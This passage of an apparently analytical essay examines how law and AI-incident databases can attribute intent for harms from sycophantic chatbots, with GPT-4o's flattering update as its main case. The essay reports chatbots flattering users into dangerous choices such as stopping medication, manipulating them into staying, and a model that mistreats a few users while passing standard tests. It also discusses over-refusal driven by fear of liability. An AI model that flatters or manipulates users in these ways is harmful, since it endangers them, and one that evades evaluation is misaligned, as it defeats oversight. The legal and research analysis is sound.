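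These presumptions work in the opposite direction from Hoffmann's default rule. If a company keeps its records secret, a coder following her rule enters "unintentional", which favours the company, whereas a European court presumes a defect if the company withholds records from it. A defect isn't the same as intent, and a coder can't order disclosure, but the European rule doesn't reward a company for hiding evidence.

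Disclosure may not reveal much about motives, though. Test results are relevant to whether a chatbot was defective, while a staff discussion about why the company wanted more daily users may not be. A judge who limits disclosure to what is necessary could exclude that discussion. Incident coders might therefore learn more about what the product did than about what anyone expected it to do.

### Could nobody have discovered the sycophancy?

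A company can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant to the test.

In California, a chatbot maker that never tests for sycophancy makes it harder for an injured person to prove malice. In the European Union, the same maker would have to show that testing couldn't have found the problem, so its ignorance would give it no advantage.

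The defence seems very unlikely to succeed for sycophancy as a general tendency. Researchers had measured sycophancy by 2022, and users noticed it in the GPT-4o update within about a day. OpenAI could point out that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself, which would help explain how the flattery arose, but a test of the finished model would still have revealed it.

Because a defect under the directive is a lack of safety, a company would do better to argue that nobody could have discovered how dangerous the flattery was. People may have known that chatbots flattered users before they knew that flattery could feed a delusion in someone with no history of mental illness. This argument might have had some force in early 2025. It would be much weaker for a model launched now, after newspapers, researchers and dozens of plaintiffs have described such cases. It would never have worked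 well for the man with the heart condition, because the danger of praising someone for stopping necessary medication is obvious.

Harder cases involve behaviour that appears only with some users. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that learned to mistreat the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so, and standard tests often missed this. A company with such a model might say that no reliable test existed. But Williams and colleagues described the problem in 2024, so the company would have to explain why following up on their paper wouldn't have worked, and each further paper of this kind makes the defence weaker.

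It is also uncertain which period's scientific knowledge determines whether a defect was discoverable. The relevant article refers to knowledge when the company released the product "or" while it still controlled it, and a company that can update its chatbot controls it for years. Suppose a company launched a chatbot in January, a defect became discoverable in June, and an injury happened in July. If the company can choose the January date, it may escape liability. The corresponding recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the company must keep up with the science for as long as it can change the product. This reading suits software better, because the company could have fixed the problem in June.

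### Differences between countries

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company, so judges in a country that misses the deadline would have to use its existing law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can.

EU countries can be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows them to be. The development risk defence is one area where it does. A country that already holds companies liable for undiscoverable defects can continue to do so, and others can introduce such a rule for particular types of product if it serves the public interest. National law also decides how courts calculate compensation and whether people can claim for pain and suffering. The same injury from the same chatbot could therefore lead to quite different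 results in two EU countries.

### "Purposefully" manipulative systems

The EU's AI Act regulates companies directly instead of compensating injured people. Article 5(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that deploy "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The manipulation must also be significantly harmful, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

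"Purposefully" seems to require intent, while "or the effect" seems to make it unnecessary. The two are consistent if the technique has to be purposeful but the distorted behaviour can be a side effect, much as the Model Penal Code separates conduct from result. A recital to the Act supports part of this reading, because it explains that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm.

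If a programmer writes a message that makes people feel guilty about leaving a companion app, the technique is plainly purposeful. It is less clear whose purpose counts if the model learned to do this by itself. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the EU's ban on manipulative techniques on 4 February 2025. As the law firm Freshfields summarises them, purposefully manipulative techniques "are designed or objectively aim to influence, alter, or control" someone's behaviour. This wording can cover learned manipulation, because a technique could "objectively aim" at something that nobody at the company intended. But Freshfields also notes that merely incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban.

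A regulator could sensibly draw this line by asking whether the manipulation helped the system score well in training. The flattery in GPT-4o did, since it earned thumbs-up clicks and training made it more common. If a companion app begs a user to stay because it is imitating a needy character from a novel, the begging may not have helped its score, in which case it would be incidental. The same words could therefore fall on either side of the line, and the regulator would need the company's training records to tell which.

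The harm requirement might exclude many cases anyway. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective farewell message kept people chatting for 98 seconds on average, which is hardly a significant harm. A regulator acting against the April 2025 update would have to link serious harm to a version available for only a few days.

Even where the ban doesn't require intent to harm, intent can affect the penalty. Under Article 99, authorities setting a fine must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent.

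### Should the law look only at effects?

The strongest practical reason to ignore intent is that outsiders can rarely prove it. The Raines' documents show that OpenAI changed its rules, but not why. But anyone with access to a chatbot can count how often it praises dangerous plans. The recitals to the product directive describe liability without fault as the "sole means" of dividing the risks of modern technology fairly.

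Effect-based rules also stop companies from benefiting from their own ignorance. If a company could defend itself by saying that nobody specified the behaviour, it would be safer from liability the less it understood its models.

Liability for effects can also make a company fix problems that a court would struggle to assess. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in ten million suffers an injury worth €500,000, compensation for the ten injuries comes to €5 million. If a better training reward would prevent them all for €2 million, a company that has to pay for the injuries will save money by adopting it, and no judge needs to decide whether a careful engineer would have done so. This works only if most injured people sue and win, which is doubtful when many won't realise that the chatbot contributed.

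Opponents worry that companies will become too cautious. Suppose a chatbot that talks sympathetically to distressed people prevents 50 hospital stays and causes five. Its maker may have to pay for the five but earns nothing for preventing the 50, so its safest policy is to refuse all such conversations. This is a serious objection to making companies pay for every harm, but a weaker one to the directive, which covers only harm caused by defective products. Nobody yet knows how judges will decide whether a chatbot that helps more people than it hurts is defective.

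This uncertainty is itself an objection. The public can reasonably expect a phone charger not to explode, but people disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be, and many want some encouragement from it. "Materially distorting" behaviour is no clearer, because advertisements and good teachers also try to change what people do. A company that can't tell where the limit is may drop useful features or ignore the rule.

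Another objection is that effect-based rules treat careful and reckless companies alike. If a company that tested for sycophancy for months and one that ignored its own testers each have a user who suffers the same injury, both may owe the same compensation. The careful company should have fewer injuries to pay for, but its care doesn't reduce what it owes for each one. The laws partly make up for this, since California's punitive damages still depend on what a company knew and the European directive leaves fault-based claims under national law untouched.

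The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules. Those who think the product directive is enough will soon have real cases to cite, but only for products launched or substantially changed from 9 December 2026 onwards.

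## Three proposals for attributing intent to companies and models

Laws that ignore intent can decide who pays for an injury, but punitive damages, criminal charges and incident database entries still require someone to judge what a company or a model meant to do. One proposal locates a company's intention in the systems it runs, and another tests for intention in the model itself. A third holds that AI systems have no intentions and that legal responsibility should depend on whether the people behind them took enough care.

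### Intention in the systems a company runs

Courts often look to a senior person's state of mind to establish the company's. English law calls this the identification theory, and California applied a similar rule about malice in the Pinto case. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Elise Bant argues that this approach suits small firms but fails in large ones, where many people below board level each know a little and software may do much of the work. For example, the OpenAI staff who noticed that HH was too eager to please may not have been the people who approved its release.

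Bant calls her alternative systems intentionality. She reasons that a company has no natural mind and can act consistently only through systems, such as procedures, software and habits that new staff learn from existing staff. Because a system exists to achieve something, she argues, a court can work out what the company intends by examining the system, without asking what any individual thought. She gives the example of someone who follows a cake recipe and gets pancakes. The first few times, it may be a mistake, but if they keep following the same steps and start selling the pancakes, they mean to make pancakes.

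Like the Model Penal Code, Bant separates conduct from result. A company that runs a system always shows an intention to engage in the conduct. A court may find that the company also intended a result if the system is apt to produce it and always or usually does. A company is reckless if it unreasonably goes ahead despite an obvious risk, or despite repeated harm that it does nothing to correct.

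Her main example is AMP, an Australian financial company that charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. Directors of large Australian banks had blamed similar charges on carelessness and "administrative errors". Bant argues that AMP's software was working as designed. The company had set it to keep deducting fees, and no working mechanism stopped the charges when customers died, as they inevitably would. She thinks that once AMP had been told about the problem and left the system running, the inference that it intended the wrongful charges "becomes irresistible".

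Bant, in *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, applies the same reasoning to Robodebt, an automated scheme the Australian government used to recover welfare debts. Government representatives first said its purpose was to protect the welfare system, then spoke of administrative error as reports of harm emerged. Under her theory, the scheme the government kept running matters more than either description.

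Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, reports that two judges of the High Court of Australia separately used systems-based reasoning to find that a college had acted knowingly and intentionally. The case was *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). The college, which taught government-funded courses, had removed safeguards from its enrolment process despite a known risk that people would enrol unwittingly or on unsuitable courses. Justice Gordon, one of the two judges, wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Bant accepts that the court's endorsement was partial. The college's conduct is closer to the Raines' allegation about the refusal rule than to the April update, because the college removed an existing protection.

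For the GPT-4o update, the relevant system would be the thumbs-up reward and the practice of choosing between versions by how much users liked them. The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy would matter little, because Bant gives more weight to what a company does than to its written policies. OpenAI clearly intended to reward approval. Whether it intended the flattery depends on the date. By Altman's account, at least two updates had come out too flattering, and at about that stage OpenAI could still call the result a mistake. OpenAI then withdrew HH within days, and Bant thinks a quick and suitable remedy may suggest that a company was careless rather than reckless.

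OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-4o as the default until August fits the theory better, because the company knew by then what its process had produced. But unlike AMP, which kept taking the money, OpenAI was building tests and safeguards during those months.

If a company kept a reward for approval after clear warnings and took no other action in response, that would be good evidence that it intended the flattery, which the reward regularly produces. It would be much weaker evidence that the company intended any injuries, because few conversations lead to injury.

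However, wrongful charges weren't the usual result of AMP's system either, since it charged customers who had died and most of its customers were alive. Bant still finds intention, because some wrongful charges were inevitable and nothing would catch them. When an AI product has hundreds of millions of users, some injuries are probably inevitable too. If inevitability were enough to show intent, every carmaker would intend road deaths, and every known side effect of a large business would count as one of its aims.

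Bant could reply that carmakers run crash tests and recall faulty cars, and that AMP's system was blameworthy partly because it lacked any such correction. This reply helps, but it makes intention depend on how good the correction is, which sounds more like a question about recklessness.

Another of her examples suggests a better limit, which is to treat only the results a system needs as intended. National Exchange sent shareholders unsolicited offers for their shares at well below their value, and 257 accepted, even though the second page gave the correct range. The scheme could make a profit only if some people made a bad decision. OpenAI doesn't need anyone to get hurt to win users' approval, so under this limit the injuries would be side effects.

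### A test for what a model intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a formal definition that makes a similar distinction. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still set the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

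In a simplified form, with $U$ standing for whatever the agent is trying to maximise, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[U \text{ from the chosen action}] \le \mathbb{E}[U \text{ from the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed}]$$

The full definition also excludes any outcome that the inequality doesn't need, which keeps out side effects such as the damage to the car.

Suppose a chatbot gets 1 point if a user approves of its reply and another 0.1 points if the reply is accurate. The man with the heart condition writes that he plans to stop taking his medication. He has a 90% chance of approving of a flattering reply, because it makes him feel that he is right, and a 50% chance of approving of a frank one. The flattering reply is worth 0.9 points on average and the frank reply 0.6, so the chatbot flatters him. The table shows what happens if the frank reply is guaranteed to have one of the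 flattering reply's effects.

| Guaranteed effect | Value of the frank reply | Would the chatbot still flatter? | Does it intend the effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He approves as often | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | No | Yes |
| He feels just as sure that he is right | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | No | Yes, as a means to approval |
| He is just as likely to stop his medication | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | Yes | No |

The last row assumes that stopping the medication doesn't affect his ratings. If the company rewarded return visits instead, and people who depended on the chatbot came back more often, dependence would be a means to a higher score and the chatbot could intend it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its reward. A developer could look for such paths before training.

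A trained model doesn't necessarily pursue its reward, though. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it still went to the end of the level, so by Ward and colleagues' test it had not intended to get the coin. GPT-4o may similarly have learned to praise people without aiming at their approval. A researcher could tell the model that a user will approve of any reply and see whether it becomes more candid. If it keeps praising the user, the flattery looks more like a habit than a way to win approval.

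Ward and colleagues tried this kind of test on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is some evidence that the model had intended to get the user medical attention.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. One explanation Ward and colleagues offer is that the extra sentence alerted the model to what the text was about. Telling a chatbot that a user will approve of anything could mislead researchers in a similar way, because the chatbot might treat this as a request for frankness. Varying the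 wording and adding controls would help. For example, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

The definition also applies to OpenAI's own decisions. If another version had been certain to satisfy users and bring them back as often as HH, the engineers would have had less reason to favour HH, so they probably intended to satisfy users and bring them back. They also intended the flattery, as a means to those results, if they knew that users liked HH because it flattered them, but not if they hadn't realised this.

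When OpenAI restored GG, it would presumably have chosen a less flattering version with the same technical gains if one had been available, so it didn't intend the remaining flattery. Under the MIT taxonomy, the flattery was intentional, because expected outcomes count as intentional. None of the five decisions involved an intention to injure anyone under this definition.

That is also why lawyers may find the definition too narrow. Under it, Wilma, the bomber, intended to kill only two of her hundred victims. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition captures only direct intent. They also list the requirements that another researcher, Hal Ashton, proposed for a legal definition. If someone bombed a plane to collect the insurance, Ashton would count the deaths as indirectly intended. The best reply is to record almost certain side effects separately, so that a narrow definition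 of intention doesn't become an excuse for them.

### Does a model's intention excuse its maker?

California's AB 316 now bars OpenAI from arguing that GPT-4o was the independent cause of any harm, like the thief who takes an unlocked car, even if tests showed that the model intended to win approval. The argument would be weak anyway. Unlike a thief, who has his own reasons, a model trained on approval would be pursuing what its maker had rewarded. Such a test result would strengthen the case that the reward led to the flattery, but it wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had intended the flattery.

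A model's intention could increase its maker's liability. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, separately from whether the system is a legal person. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper argues that the conduct may be attributable to developers, deployers or users. This approach might help the Raines, who rely partly on a criminal law that requires someone to have acted deliberately. But it could also punish a company for a state of mind that nobody there had, so a court would need a good reason to treat the model's intention as the company's.

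### Judging the people behind the model

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume that today's AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. They worry that laws requiring intent could therefore leave nobody liable when a company uses AI to do something that would be unlawful if a person did it.

They suggest that, where necessary, a court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. More importantly, they argue that the people who design, maintain and use AI should have to take reasonable care, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human actor. Where humans already face a stricter standard, it would apply to AI too. A company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

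Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason to require proof of intent is to protect people's freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person accused of making online threats at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the messages as threats of violence. Otherwise, people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A chatbot has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear, but fearful developers might make it refuse too many harmless requests. A court should consider that drawback when deciding what counts as reasonable care.

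Ayres and Balkin's worked examples are defamation and copyright, but much of what they say about defamation also applies to sycophancy. They would require developers to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test thoroughly and keep updating the system as problems appear. Warning users wouldn't excuse careless design. If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third offers it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its role.

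On this approach, the disputed Slack messages about HH matter much less. OpenAI added a reward for approval without testing for sycophancy before launch, although such tests existed. A court could find this careless without deciding what anyone at OpenAI believed. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the update looks reasonable. Its conduct from then until August is harder to judge, because the court would have to decide whether OpenAI worked quickly enough on its tests and safeguards.

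OpenAI could object that nobody foresaw how several changes would combine to weaken the reward that restrained sycophancy. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about negligence and AI agents, argues that developers shouldn't escape responsibility just because the exact path to a harm was novel, complex or obscure. This seems right for sycophancy, which was broadly predictable.

A more serious problem is that a standard of care doesn't distinguish a careless company from one that deliberately ignored a danger. Bant similarly points out that holding a company strictly liable expresses less condemnation than finding that it acted knowingly. She also notes that intention tends to matter later in a case, even when liability doesn't depend on it. Australian law, for example, prohibits misleading conduct whatever the company intended, but courts consider intention when they set the fine.

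Ayres and Balkin have a partial answer, because they would keep the ordinary rules on intent for some human users. Someone who writes a prompt to defame a public figure would still act with malice. By the same logic, a court could punish a manager who knowingly released a dangerous model. But they also want the law to judge people who design AI by a standard of reasonableness instead of recklessness, knowledge or purpose, so it isn't clear how far the exception would extend.

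Their presumption about foreseeable consequences is less useful for incident databases. It would treat the chatbot as intending the man's hospital stay if that was foreseeable, although under Ward and colleagues' definition the chatbot intended only his approval and what led to it. A coder who recorded the presumed intention as fact would mistake a legal device for evidence about the model.

### What an incident form would need

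These proposals require more information than a single entry for intent can hold. To apply Bant's theory, a coder needs to know what the company rewarded, when it learned of a problem and what it did next. Australian courts have used training scripts, pay incentives and complaints procedures to establish what a company's system was, and an incident form could link to similar records. The test by Ward and colleagues requires access to the version of the model involved in the incident, so the form should identify that version and describe any experiments on it. For Ayres and Balkin's proposal, the form should record the precautions the company took and those available at the time.

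A practical form could have separate entries for the design choice, the behaviour and the injury. Each would have a scale of intent (aimed at, foreseen, disregarded or unforeseen) and a "not known" option. The table shows how a coder might record the release of HH.

| What the coder records | Relation to it | First known warning | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design choice: reward thumbs-up clicks | Aimed at | Not applicable | OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 |
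| Behaviour: flattery | Disputed: disregarded or unforeseen | Published research by 2022; staff concerns about HH before release | Employees' accounts to the New York Times, partly disputed by OpenAI |
| Injury: serious harm to a user | Not known | General concerns among staff in 2020 | A former policy researcher's recollection; no injury firmly linked to HH |

The restoration of GG would need its own record, because by then OpenAI had reason to expect some flattery. Both models had the same fault, but a coder can use the date of the first warning to tell the two decisions apart. The entry should also specify who received the warning.

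Existing schemes do parts of this. Hoffmann suggests a finer scale of intent for future work and traces a "chain of harm" from an AI system's deployment to the injury. The chain separates the system's behaviour from its result, but a training reward falls outside it because the company chose the reward before deployment. CSET's 2023 scheme separates a system's purpose from the harm that occurred. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy records evidence and certainty, but not intent. No published incident scheme appears to combine all these features.

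A longer form would take more time and give coders more chances to disagree. Where two coders would both have entered "unintentional", one might now enter "disregarded" and the other "unforeseen". Many fields would also remain "not known" if a coder had only a news story. That is better than a guess, and the coder could fill them in later if a court released the company's records.

The most useful single field to add to a database would probably be the date the company first received a warning. A coder can sometimes establish it from a dated email or complaint, without judging anyone's motives. It separates harm that came before the warning from harm the company allowed to continue.
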